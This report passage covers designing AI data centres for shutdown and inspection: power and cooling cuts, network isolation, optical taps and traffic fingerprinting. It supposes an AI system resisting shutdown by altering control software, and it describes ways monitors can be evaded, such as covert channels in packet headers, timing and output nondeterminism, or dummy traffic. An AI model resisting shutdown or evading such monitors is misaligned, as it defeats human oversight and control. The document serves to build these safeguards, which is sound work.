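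Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a more cautious estimate of one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. For new chips with stronger security, they estimate two to five years, including the time for these chips to replace most of the old ones. Their estimates probably differ from those of Harack and colleagues partly because a tamper-proof enclosure around an accelerator is harder to make than a sensor on a cable.

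Petrie and Aarne give a longer range for new chips, 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. They guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, then add the 2.7 to 3.9 years it takes older chips to lose their importance. An operator designing a site now can't count on such chips for its first order, and perhaps not for its second.

They also describe a quicker route. Each server tray in an NVL72 rack has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty, and a secure processor could plug into one of them. Another option is to replace the card that connects the accelerator to the network. Either would be easier for an attacker to detach than a function built into the chip, so it would probably need a protective enclosure. To keep both options open, a designer only needs to leave at least one suitable slot free in every tray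 and choose servers with replaceable network cards.

The number of monitoring devices needed depends on how much uncertainty is acceptable. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that small margins of error may require a sensor or network tap for every chip, while one per rack might be enough if larger errors are acceptable. The example site would need 50,000 devices at one per chip, or about 695 at one per rack. Preparing for one per rack is fairly easy, but one per chip would affect the design of the servers, and the most thorough network taps would require changes to proprietary hardware next to the chip.

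Baker and colleagues also explain that a security flaw in the chip is so serious because manufacturers can correct some firmware but typically can't repair hardware after production. Replacing 4 million accelerators at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars. At the same price, replacing the example site's 50,000 would cost 1.5 billion dollars, roughly 140 times the value of the computing time lost in the 72-hour outage. Few operators would do that before the chips were due for replacement.

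A monitoring device at the network boundary requires no changes to the accelerators. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that records a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. They intend it to be retrofittable at sites with 100,000 or more accelerators, and expect the parts for a representative device to cost less than the engineers' time needed to build it. They have not yet validated the design in practice. The example site can reasonably reserve space for such a device, but buying a production version would be premature.

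Almost all of these figures are expert judgement. Scher and Thiergart describe their estimates as rough. Baker and colleagues drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews for a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. The estimate of how quickly old chips lose their importance is based on Epoch AI's data on the installed computing power of successive chip generations, but the years that Petrie and Aarne add for redesign are a guess. None of the lead times comes from a completed installation at a large AI site. They are good enough for deciding what to prepare for, but not for pricing the work.

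### Safeguards by design in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs cameras, seals and detectors inside plants run by others to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It encourages designers to plan for this equipment from the start, a practice known as safeguards by design.

In *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, Whitlock (2025), of the agency, gives examples that would be familiar to a data-centre builder: wall brackets, conduits, instrument cabinets, and openings through walls. He says that these typically cost little to include early in the design but a significant amount once the design is final or the plant is built.

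CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, show why some monitors have to be built into the plant. Operators refuel the reactors while they are running, and inspectors can't reach the fuel until it arrives in the storage pool. From the late 1970s, engineers therefore developed monitors to detect fuel leaving the core and counters to track the fuel bundles, and included both in the standard design. At Japan's Rokkasho plant, which reprocesses used nuclear fuel, the agency worked with the operator and the Japanese authorities from the late 1980s, during design and construction, to develop unattended monitoring and sampling systems. Some of the equipment served both the operator and the inspectors.

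Sharing equipment this way would also suit the example site, whose operator needs power meters for its own purposes. An outside party could receive a copy of the readings if it had a way to check that nobody had altered them.

The nuclear cases show that early cooperation can put monitoring equipment in places that inspectors can't reach later. They don't show how much money this saves, since Whitlock gives no cost figures and doesn't compare these plants with similar ones that added their equipment afterwards. He also works for the agency that promotes the practice. His claim about conduits and brackets is still believable because it matches ordinary experience of construction.

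The practice is voluntary. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants*, a 2017 guide, has no legal status and adds no requirements, but it helps designers meet existing obligations. A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to send the agency preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant, so the designer knows early that inspectors will come and roughly what they will want. A data-centre designer has no equivalent inspector to consult and has to guess what a future one would ask for.

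One of Whitlock's hypothetical examples suggests a partial remedy. In it, a power company that wants a storage facility for used fuel includes safeguards in its request for bids, so suppliers compete to provide them and the winning design makes seals easy to apply and check. The operator of the example site could likewise write its shutdown and monitoring requirements into its tenders for switchgear and servers, without waiting for a regulator.

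### The American wiretapping law of 1994

Telephone networks are a precedent for making monitoring capability compulsory. As American carriers moved to digital equipment, police found some wiretaps harder to carry out. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required carriers to be able to isolate a subscriber's calls and deliver them to the authorities under a lawful order.

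Congress treated old and new equipment differently. It authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment they had installed by 1 January 1995. If the government did not pay for a modification, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment compliant themselves, because they could plan for the cost.

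The 500 million dollars is a budget for reimbursing carriers. It excludes what they spent on newer equipment, so it understates the programme's total cost, and dividing it by the number of telephone switches would not give a reliable price per retrofit. It does indicate that legislators expected retrofits to be so expensive that they couldn't just make carriers pay for them.

The act made interception a standard function of American telephone networks, but later than Congress had planned. Carriers had until October 1998 to comply, but the industry published its technical standard only in December 1997, and the FBI thought it left out capabilities the law required. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, moved the main deadline to June 2000 because compliant equipment was not ready. It also required several of the functions the FBI wanted, but in 2000 a federal appeals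 court sent some of those requirements back for reconsideration. A carrier that bought equipment early could have ended up with the wrong functions. Attackers have also abused built-in interception systems, and built-in shutdown controls carry the same danger.

A similar exemption for old equipment would work unevenly in AI data centres. Operators would replace exempt accelerators within several years, but exempt switchgear could remain for decades. A legislator who wanted to limit retrofit costs could reasonably exempt existing chips, but would have to decide separately whether to pay for new breakers or accept that older halls will be hard to shut down.

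### The case against committing early

CALEA's disputed standard illustrates one good reason to wait before installing AI monitoring devices. There is still no agreement on what they should record, who should be able to read the records, or how the devices should connect. An operator that installs one design throughout its racks today may have to remove it if a regulator or a large customer chooses another. A tap that works on today's network may also be too slow for the next one.

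Delay may be an even stronger objection. ASHRAE's commissioning guidance says that builders now start construction with partly finished designs, because speed is one of the main measures of success, and that penalties for late delivery are rising. By the earlier arithmetic, each day of delay in opening the example site costs 3.6 million dollars in lost computing, so a three-day delay costs as much in lost computing as the 72-hour retrofit. If adding a monitoring system delays the opening by a month, closing the site later to install it would have been cheaper.

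The operator may also never be required to add the mechanism. If the operator puts the probability of needing the 72-hour retrofit at one in four, the expected loss of computing time is worth 2.7 million dollars. Spending 5 million dollars now to avoid that loss would be a poor investment on cost alone, although the operator might still want the mechanism for safety.

Preparing the building for equipment without installing it yet answers much of this. A conduit does not depend on the format of the data it will carry, and an empty rack can hold whichever device is eventually chosen. The IAEA makes the same case for nuclear plants, where early planning can leave room for technology that does not exist yet. Preparation is also less likely than installation to delay the opening, as long as the designers include it before they order the switchgear and lay out the cable routes. Adding it after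 that could delay the opening.

But an empty conduit provides no monitoring until the operator installs the device. If an incident occurs before then, the preparation will only have shortened the repair. The operator should therefore decide in advance what would trigger installation, such as the publication of a standard, a successful trial at another site, or a new legal duty. It also has to protect the reserved space, because teams that need capacity in a hurry may take spare ports and racks. The drawings should show what each port and rack is for, and someone should have to approve any other use.

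Preparation is not enough for mechanisms in the "built in" class. There is also less reason to wait for them, because most don't depend on an AI standard. A breaker has to interrupt current whatever the reason for the shutdown, and separate supplies for each hall also help with fires and repairs. Attestation is the main exception, because its standards are still changing and the hardware has to be chosen with the chips. The operator can ask for the best attestation support available in the first order, along with a written commitment to firmware updates, and plan to raise the requirement when it replaces the accelerators.

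## Designing power and cooling so that they can be cut safely

The breakers downstream of the batteries belong in the original design because opening the grid connection doesn't stop the computers.

### When the grid feed opens

Users may not notice if the utility opens the example site's main breaker at full load. Within milliseconds, the UPS detects the loss of voltage and supplies the computers from its batteries. The site's controls usually wait a few seconds in case the grid comes back, then signal the diesel generators to start. The engines typically reach full speed within about half a minute. Transfer switches then connect the switchboards to the generators, the cooling plant restarts and the batteries begin to recharge.

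Carrying 100 megawatts for five minutes takes 100 × 5/60 = 8.3 megawatt-hours of battery energy. If the generators don't start, the site stops after five minutes, or after ten if the operator halves the load first. Power Magazine's *From Backup to Prime Power* notes that most UPS systems last only a few minutes, but some last a couple of hours. Two hours at the example site would take 200 megawatt-hours.

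A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the whole site would use 27,000 litres an hour. An assumed store of 1.3 million litres would last 48 hours, which is 96 times the 30 minutes that the requirements allow for stopping the whole site. Tanker deliveries could keep the site running longer.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia has had at least three such events. The best documented happened on 10 July 2024, after a transmission line failed. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load moved to backup power, and most of it stayed off the grid for hours. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces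 reliability standards for the grid. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, reports another loss of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025 and one of about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026.

In 2024 and 2026, the data centres' own controls disconnected them from the grid. A UPS would respond in the same way to a deliberate cut, but these events don't show what a determined utility could do, because no authority was trying to shut the data centres down.

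These events also show that a utility's meter can't confirm a shutdown. In July 2024, grid operators saw the load disappear while the computers were still running on batteries and generators. An outside party that needs proof of a shutdown has to measure the current on the computers' side of the backup equipment.

### Opening every source

Cutting all power to the site requires one coordinated action across the grid, the batteries, the generators and any on-site power plant. The shutdown command should first block the generators from starting and the transfer switches from moving. It should then disconnect the output of every UPS and the bypass around it, and open the breakers from the grid and the power plant.

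The number of breakers depends on where the batteries are. NERC describes central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts, so the example site would need 20 to 50 of them, before spares. Wiring 50 breakers to open together is manageable. Other data centres use small units in the racks, typically 3 to 4 kilowatts each, and the site would need 25,000 to 33,000 of those. Wiring a separate trip circuit to each would be impractical, so the shutdown command would probably have to go over the management network and rely on firmware in every rack. Central batteries are therefore the better choice for a site that has to stop reliably.

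A third type of UPS stores energy in a flywheel and uses a clutch to start a diesel engine. According to NERC, staff usually have to switch its load back to the grid manually, so it can keep a hall running on diesel long after the grid recovers. To stop it, staff have to disconnect its output and shut off the engine.

On-site power plants complicate the cut further. When the computers' breakers open, a gas turbine that supplies only the data centre suddenly has almost no load and speeds up until its controls reduce the fuel. The shutdown command therefore has to reach the plant's controls as well. This arrangement may become common. Power Magazine cites a Bloom Energy survey in which 27 per cent of data centres were expected to rely entirely on on-site generation by 2030, though the figure may be high because Bloom sells such equipment.

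The operator can stop computation without cutting all power to the site, by opening the breakers between the batteries and the racks without shutting off any power source. Pumps, fire detection and logging then still have power, and nobody has to disable the generators before they start. A complete cut is mainly for fires, floods and cases where the breakers nearest the racks have failed.

### Dividing the site so that one part can stop

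The example site has ten halls, each holding 5,000 accelerators and drawing 10 megawatts. Each hall has about 69 racks on 12 busways. The designer gives each hall two switchboards so that it can be shut down on its own. The computing board supplies the racks, and the essential board supplies the coolant pumps, fire detection, lighting, door locks, management network and log storage. The shutdown command disconnects only the computing board.

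If racks have duplicate power feeds, the shutdown command has to disconnect both, along with any cross-connection from a neighbouring hall. Otherwise the redundant supply restores power to the racks a moment after it is cut. Breakers on each busway make it possible to cut power to only six racks when the problem is confined to one row.

If the essential equipment uses 200 kilowatts per hall, the whole site needs 2 megawatts after the computers stop. Fuel that lasts two days at full load would then last about 100 days, if the operator runs one suitably sized generator instead of dozens of idling ones. Investigators would have power for cameras and log storage throughout.

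Cooling has to keep running until the computers have shut down. Suppose a hall's coolant loop holds 50 cubic metres of water and absorbs 9 megawatts of heat. Heating that much water by 1°C takes about 209 megajoules, so if the pumps keep running but the loop can't release heat outdoors, the water warms by 10°C in just under four minutes. If the pumps stop too, only the small amount of water in the cold plates is left to cool the chips, and they will throttle or switch off much sooner.

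The pumps therefore need battery power, and the equipment that releases heat outdoors needs a backup supply. ASHRAE recommends emergency heat rejection, such as dry coolers on backup power. Each hall also needs its own coolant loop, or valves that can isolate its part of a shared loop, so that stopping it doesn't disturb the flow to neighbouring halls.

### Ordered and abrupt shutdown

In an ordered shutdown, software saves the work and switches off the servers before the breakers open. An abrupt one starts with the breakers.

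| | Ordered shutdown | Abrupt cut |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training saves a checkpoint, services finish or redirect requests, and servers send their last logs | Training loses its work since the last checkpoint, and unfinished writes and unsent logs disappear |
| Hardware | Servers switch off normally | A few power supplies, drives or accelerators may not restart |
| Heat | Pumps remove the remaining heat | Little risk if the pumps keep running; serious risk if cooling stops first |
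| Restart | Probably a few hours | Perhaps a day or more, including checks of storage and hardware |

The restart times are rough planning estimates, but the data loss is easier to calculate. A checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, including the extra values that training software keeps for each one, so a checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model takes up 12 terabytes. Storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second can save it in two minutes, well before the batteries run out.

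If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt cut loses half an hour of work on average. Across the site's 50,000 accelerators, that is 25,000 accelerator-hours, or $75,000 at the earlier price of $3 per accelerator-hour. Hardware losses could easily be larger. If one accelerator in a thousand failed permanently, replacing those 50 at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million.

An ordered shutdown is better for a fault or a legal dispute, but riskier against an AI system that resists, because it gives the system a warning and several minutes to act, and it depends on software that the system may have altered. A sensible design starts the ordered procedure and a separate timer together. When the timer expires, the breakers open even if the software has not finished. Responders can also open the breakers without waiting for the timer.

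### Emergency power-off

Many data centres already have a control, usually called emergency power-off (EPO), that cuts power to a whole room. Its main purpose is to protect people, especially firefighters who might otherwise work among live equipment.

In the United States, the rules are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which states and cities adopt in different editions. The article allows more flexible wiring in computer rooms that meet certain conditions, one of which is having a way to disconnect the room's electronic equipment. The disconnect must also cut power to the room's dedicated ventilation and air conditioning and close the fire and smoke dampers. If there is a UPS in the room, the disconnect generally has to separate the battery from its load as well. Designers can divide a room into zones if they can keep fire and smoke in one zone from spreading to the others.

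An emergency power-off button is not always required. A designer can avoid the requirement by wiring the room under the general rules of the National Electrical Code, giving up the flexibility of Article 645. The article also exempts certain critical systems from remote disconnect controls if the site meets conditions that include an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff always available to advise firefighters, and suitable fire detection and suppression.

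Operators dislike single shutoff buttons because one error can cut power despite all the redundancy. A visitor may mistake the button for a door release, or a technician may trigger it while testing the fire alarm. A fault in its wiring can trip both power feeds at once. At the example site, an accidental cut followed by six idle hours would cost $900,000 in lost computing, before repairs and contract penalties.

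Some breakers open when their trip coil receives power, so a broken wire or a flat control battery can prevent a shutdown. Others open when they lose control power, which makes them harder to disable but means that a loose wire causes an outage. For the example site, a reasonable compromise is the first type, with two separately supplied coils and an alarm that sounds if either coil's circuit breaks.

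An AI shutdown can build on existing emergency power off (EPO) equipment, but it should have a separate command. A firefighter may need the air conditioning off and the batteries disconnected, while someone stopping a dangerous workload needs cooling and logging to keep running. Both commands can use the same breakers for the racks, with the fire command also cutting power to the cooling equipment.

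### When a large load disappears from the grid

Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large load disappears, they briefly produce too much power, their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power.

The July 2024 event began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried to restore the line three times from each end, producing six faults in 82 seconds. Protection equipment cleared each fault correctly within 66 milliseconds, but nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal during the faults.

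A UPS can handle one such dip and return to the grid almost at once. But some of the data centres had controls that counted the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. A NERC (2025) presentation on the event calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid.

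Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked 7 per cent above nominal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which support voltage, to bring it down. NERC concluded that neither change was dangerous but that larger losses could be.

The July 2026 event was more than twice as large. According to the utility Dominion's preliminary findings, 2,970 megawatts of demand disconnected first, and the resulting high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (PJM measured a total fall of 3,779 megawatts, slightly less than the two combined.) PJM brought supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes, well within the 30 allowed. The second wave shows that a shutdown that disconnects one group of data centres could push others onto backup power.

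Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the failure came from poor coordination. Each data centre's settings suited its own building, but operators had copied similar designs across the region without coordinating them with the utilities' reclosing equipment. His criticism carries some weight because he designs these systems and might be expected to defend the industry.

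A gigawatt of load that reconnects without warning is as hard to balance as one that disconnects. NERC recommends that operating agreements include a ramp rate for reconnecting. In March, PJM (2026) presented lessons from later losses of crypto-mining load, including the need to coordinate cooling equipment better during voltage dips and to study further why restoration times vary. In July 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for computing loads by 31 December, but PJM does not expect minimum requirements for staying connected through disturbances until 2027. Texas has had its own requirements since August.

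### Throttling on a grid operator's signal

Several AI sites have reduced their load gradually and on request. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that software from Emerald AI controlled 256 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. On two days in May 2025, the software cut the cluster's power by 25 per cent for three hours during peak local electricity demand, with a 15-minute ramp at each end.

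The software could do this by lowering the GPUs' power limits, pausing jobs, or giving a job fewer GPUs. The researchers, in consultation with industry partners, had labelled each job by how much slowing it could tolerate, from none to 50 per cent over several hours, and the software chose a combination that kept each job within its limit. It saved a checkpoint before pausing or shrinking a training job. The researchers ran 33 experiments and reported that every one met its power target without breaking a job's performance limit.

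A 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 newer GPUs responded faster in a London trial in December 2025, described in Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026). The cluster cut its power by 30 per cent within 40 seconds of an emergency signal that came without warning. In another test it cut power by 40 per cent in about a minute. Other reductions lasted between 2 and 10 hours, and the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 per cent of normal performance.

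Published summaries differ on some details. NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* lists the emergency cut as 30 seconds. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports more than 200 simulated events, but the technical report lists 22 events with more than 200 separate power targets. Neither difference changes the main finding that a signal from outside the building can slow accelerators within about a minute.

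The method is less certain to work at full scale. The example site draws about 770 times as much power as the London cluster. The Phoenix researchers measured the GPUs' own power, and a 25 per cent cut in GPU power at the example site would save only 10 of the 100 megawatts, plus some cooling power. Emerald AI sells the software and helped write both reports, and NVIDIA, which took part in both trials, invests in Emerald AI.

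The trials also tested cooperative workloads. Nobody tried to tamper with the control software, which in Phoenix relied on a program running on each server alongside the jobs it managed. A fall in power at one site also doesn't always mean the computation has stopped. Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex* describes a later demonstration that reduced the load on Virginia's grid by moving work to Chicago.

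### A staged ramp-down

Throttling first and then cutting power hall by hall gives the grid time to adjust. The right speed for the reduction depends on the local network, so the designer has to agree on it with the utility. For the example site, we assume that the load may fall by up to 10 megawatts a minute.

| Minutes after the decision | Action | Load at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Cut outside connections, stop new jobs and notify the grid operator | 100 MW |
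| 1–5 | Save checkpoints, pause jobs and lower the accelerators' power limits | 75 MW |
| 5–15 | Switch off the servers and open the computing boards, one hall a minute | 2 MW |
| 15–20 | Confirm that no current reaches any rack and lock the breakers open | 2 MW |

The steepest stage averages 7.3 megawatts a minute, and the whole sequence leaves 10 of the permitted 30 minutes for dealing with faults. If responders believe that an AI system is resisting, they can skip the checkpoints and open the breakers immediately. Cutting power to one 10-megawatt hall a minute would end all computation in ten minutes without exceeding the assumed limit.

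Cutting power to the whole site at once should remain possible in an extreme case. If the frequency rise in the July 2024 event scales with the lost load, losing 100 megawatts of load would raise the same grid's frequency by only about 0.003 hertz. The effect on local voltage could be more serious, so the utility should study it before the site opens.

Abruptly cutting power to a 1.2-gigawatt campus, like the one at Abilene, would remove nearly as much load as the third voltage dip did in Virginia, and from the much smaller Texas grid. Ramping down at 10 megawatts a minute would take two hours. To finish within 30 minutes, the ramp would have to start immediately and run at 40 megawatts a minute.

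The computers could also stop before the grid load does. A battery, or the large electric heaters that engineers use to test generators, would absorb the power while the site's draw falls gradually. For the example site, a steady ten-minute ramp would mean absorbing an average of 50 megawatts, or 8.3 megawatt-hours in total. The UPS batteries can store that much energy, but they are normally full and may charge too slowly, so the site would need separate equipment. A 1.2-gigawatt campus with a 30-minute ramp would have to absorb 300 megawatt-hours, so agreeing on a faster ramp with the utility would be more practical.

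### Choices that are hard to change

After construction, the operator can still adjust ramp rates, the order in which halls stop, the shutdown timer and the number of voltage dips that triggers a switch to backup power. Savalia expects that keeping data centres connected through grid disturbances will take a mix of new settings, vendor firmware and design changes with lead times of several years. He says some existing equipment can't stay connected through them.

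The batteries are much harder to move. Replacing rack batteries with central ones means finding new rooms, rewiring the halls and replacing working equipment. Splitting a shared switchboard into separate computing and essential boards after construction means tracing every circuit and shutting down parts of the hall.

The generator layout is also hard to change later. If all the generators feed one common switchboard, any of them can support any hall, which improves reliability, but staff can then block backup power to a single hall only with that hall's breakers. If each hall has its own group of generators, staff can lock out that group without affecting the other halls, but the site needs more spare engines. The common switchboard is reasonable for the example site if every hall has two breakers in series on each feed, so that one breaker stuck closed can't keep the hall running.

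## Laying out the network for isolation and inspection

Opening a hall's breakers stops every workload in the hall and erases whatever its accelerators hold in memory. Cutting a network link can stop one kind of work while leaving the machines on, so investigators can still examine what is in memory. The precision of the cut depends on how the designer has divided the site's networks.

### Five networks and what each cut stops

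The example site has five networks. Links inside each rack join its 72 accelerators, and a network called the fabric joins the racks into a training cluster. The storage network connects the servers to datasets, models and checkpoints. The outside connections carry users' requests in and answers out. Staff control and repair the machines over the management network.

| Network | What a cut stops | What carries on |
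|---|---|---|
| Links inside a rack | Jobs that span several servers in the rack, including every copy of the example model | Jobs that fit on one server |
| Fabric between racks | Training across racks | Services and small training runs that fit in one rack |
| Storage network | Loading models and saving checkpoints | Work already loaded, possibly for weeks |
| Outside connections | Service to users, tenants' remote access, copying data out | Training on data already at the site |
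| Management network | Staff's remote control of the servers and much of the telemetry | Every workload |

The fabric is the best place to interrupt a large training run. Cutting the storage network is much less reliable, because the run could continue with training data held on the servers' own drives. At 4 bytes per token, the example model's 20 trillion training tokens take up only 80 terabytes. Without the storage network, though, a crash would lose all the work since the run's last checkpoint.

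Redundancy complicates cutting off the network fabric, as it does cutting off power. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), the company's description of a fabric used in several large training clusters, recommends a "multiplane" layout, in which several parallel networks share the traffic. To isolate a rack, the operator has to disable its ports on every plane.

Builders can save money by running several of these networks over the same switches and separating them in software. But a fault in a shared switch, or a stolen password for it, can then affect them all. At the example site, the management network and the outside connections have their own switches and cables.

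### A few controlled ways out

All outside fibre enters the example site through two boundary rooms at opposite ends of the building, so a fire or digging accident can't disconnect every customer at once. Each room has a separate link to each of the ten halls, for 20 links in total. Staff can isolate a hall by disconnecting its two links.

The paths that designers forget are harder to control. A cooling supplier may have its own maintenance line, a generator may report faults through a mobile modem, and the office wireless network may reach further than anyone intended. The designer should route all of these through the boundary rooms or remove them.

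The two rooms also make it practical to enforce the cap of 1 gigabit per second on outbound data, with half the allowance in each. But the cap is tight for a site that mainly serves customers. 50,000 accelerators running the example model could generate up to 25 million tokens a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chat service that sends one token at a time wraps each in about 200 bytes of formatting. That comes to 40 gigabits per second, 40 times the cap. A bare token needs about 17 bits, so the whole site's text would take 425 megabits per second. The operator can therefore keep the cap if the site sends bare tokens and servers outside the capped connection add the formatting. A site that generates images or video would need a higher cap.

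### Firewall rules and physical disconnection

A firewall forwards or discards traffic according to rules. It is the right tool for cutting off one workload within the required minute, because it can block that workload's addresses and leave neighbouring workloads connected. But the physical connection remains, so traffic can resume if an administrator, or someone with an administrator's password, lifts the block. A flaw in the firewall's software may also let traffic past it, and traffic that the rules allow can carry hidden data.

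A physical disconnect removes the path itself. Staff can unplug the fibre, or a relay can cut the power to the equipment that sends light down it. An inspector can confirm the result by looking at the loose connector or holding a light meter to it, without trusting any software. The relay should stay open until someone resets it by hand in the boundary room, so that a remote attacker can't reconnect the site.

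A physical disconnect cuts off every tenant on the link, so the example site uses firewall rules to isolate single workloads. It disconnects a hall or the whole site when responders no longer trust those rules.

### Keeping the management network alive

The management network has its own switches in every hall, powered from the essential board. If it shared switches with the workloads, cutting off a workload could lock staff out of the servers they were trying to stop. The network also needs a control room inside the building, because a full disconnection shuts out remote staff. At least one authorised person has to be on site, or close enough to arrive within the time limit.

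The management network is also an attractive target. A workload that takes over a server may reach the small controller that manages that server, and from there try to reach the controllers of other servers. The switches should therefore let each controller communicate only with the control room. Remote access to the network should pass through the boundary rooms on a separate line with its own disconnect.

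### Where optical taps go and what they copy

A passive optical tap is a glass splitter on a fibre. It sends part of the light, say 30 per cent, to a recorder and lets the rest continue. The splitter needs no power, so the link keeps working if the recorder fails. Switches can also copy traffic, but whoever controls the switch can turn the copying off.

Baker and colleagues compare places to put a network tap. Tapping a single chip's connections to its memory or its neighbours would reveal the most, but those connections carry terabytes a second. Taps between servers or racks would reveal less, but the equipment there is slower, more modular and more openly documented. An optical tap also needs an optical cable, so it would not work on the links inside an NVL72 rack, which are copper.

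At the example site, the natural places for splitters are the patch panels where fibres from the racks meet the fabric's switches, and the 20 links to the boundary rooms. Splitters are easiest to fit while contractors are laying the fibre. Diverting 30 per cent of the light weakens the signal by about 1.5 decibels, and some short 400-gigabit links can lose only about 3 decibels in total, including losses at connectors. A designer who plans for splitters can choose shorter runs or stronger transmitters. Adding splitters later interrupts each link and may make a working link unreliable.

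Copying everything the accelerators send over the fabric could also take 200,000 splitters, because some 400-gigabit links use four fibres in each direction.

### Why nobody can record everything

If each accelerator has one 400-gigabit link to the fabric, the total is:

*50,000 × 400 gigabits per second = 20 petabits per second = 2.5 petabytes per second*

That counts only what the accelerators send, because including what they receive would count the same data twice. At full rate, the recorders would fill about 89 drives of 28 terabytes every second. At the price Cankaya and colleagues assume, about €500 per drive, a day of recording would cost nearly €4 billion in drives, more than twice the cost of replacing every accelerator. Real links are not always full, but full capture would be impractical even at a tenth of the rate. Newer fabrics run at 800 gigabits per second, which doubles the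 figures.

Sampling one millionth of the traffic would cut the volume to 216 terabytes a day at full rate, or about 39 petabytes over the site's 180-day retention period. Storing that would take roughly 1,400 drives, costing about €700,000. The recorders would cost more, because each one still has to receive a link at full speed to choose its samples. An operator could save money by using fewer recorders and moving them among the taps at random.

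The other approach is to store a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all. A hash proves what the data was only if the operator can produce the same data later. Keeping the original data is practical for the outside connections, but on the fabric the operator would have to store the 20 petabits per second or rerun the work so exactly that it produces identical traffic.

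### Checking declared workloads against traffic

The simplest check uses flow records, which switches can produce and which list the sender, receiver, time and size of each transfer, but not its content. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used these records to find training jobs on a production platform whose operator can't see its tenants' settings. Their software groups accelerators that exchange traffic, then uses the floor plan to merge groups that occupy the same servers, because traffic inside a server doesn't pass through the switches. It infers the training steps from the timing and size of the transfers.

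The software used one minute of records to identify 19 training jobs on 2,880 accelerators, and the tenants confirmed the result. In five jobs of 1,024 accelerators each, it correctly classified every pair of communicating accelerators by the type of data they exchanged. Its reconstruction of one job's timeline was within 0.3 per cent of the job's own records.

This is the best-tested method of its kind, and at the example site it could reveal accelerators that are training without a matching entry in the job scheduler. But Jiang and colleagues built it to diagnose slow jobs, and the tenants in the tests had no reason to hide anything. A tenant with something to hide could send dummy traffic between two jobs to make them look like one. The records show that training is under way and on how many accelerators, but not what the model is learning.

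Baker and colleagues outline a more ambitious protocol that would examine the data itself. Taps would save random samples of the data entering and leaving the accelerators, including the small programs the accelerators run. An inspector would rerun some of those programs on trusted machines to confirm that they do what the operator says, then check whether all the samples fit the declared code. Baker and colleagues describe the last step as an unsolved problem. If the accelerators encrypt their traffic, the operator would also have to disclose some keys, which could be confined to machines the operator supervises.

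The fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose leaves the fabric alone. It would sit just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic, and would work in four steps:

1. It overwrites fields in each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that the operator and the inspector generate jointly.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
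3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. Optical splitters let each side check the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same hash.

The number of records an inspector needs to check depends on how much cheating they will tolerate, not on the volume of traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record.

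The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Rerunning a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, so the inspector has to accept small differences, and a cheat can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this can leak about 0.1 bits per token. They calculate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model this way in under three days. At the example site's 25 million tokens a second, the leak would be 2.5 megabits per second and the same theft would take 37 days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would shrink the leak, and some developers already use it.

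For legitimate users, the main drawback is a delay of perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds, which a chat user would barely notice. The operator also has to keep the original data, which at the example site could reach 78 petabytes over 180 days. Drives to hold that much would cost about €1.4 million, or less with compression. The device has been tested only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, though other researchers have built packet-scrubbing equipment that works at 100 gigabits per second.

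### Slow links between groups of chips

Another proposal would limit network bandwidth to make large-scale training impractical, so no traffic would need to be inspected. Accelerators training one model together exchange enormous updates, while a model answering questions needs to transmit only a small amount of text. An operator could leave the links within a small group of accelerators at full speed and restrict those between groups. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find restrictions on bandwidth or delay in five of them.

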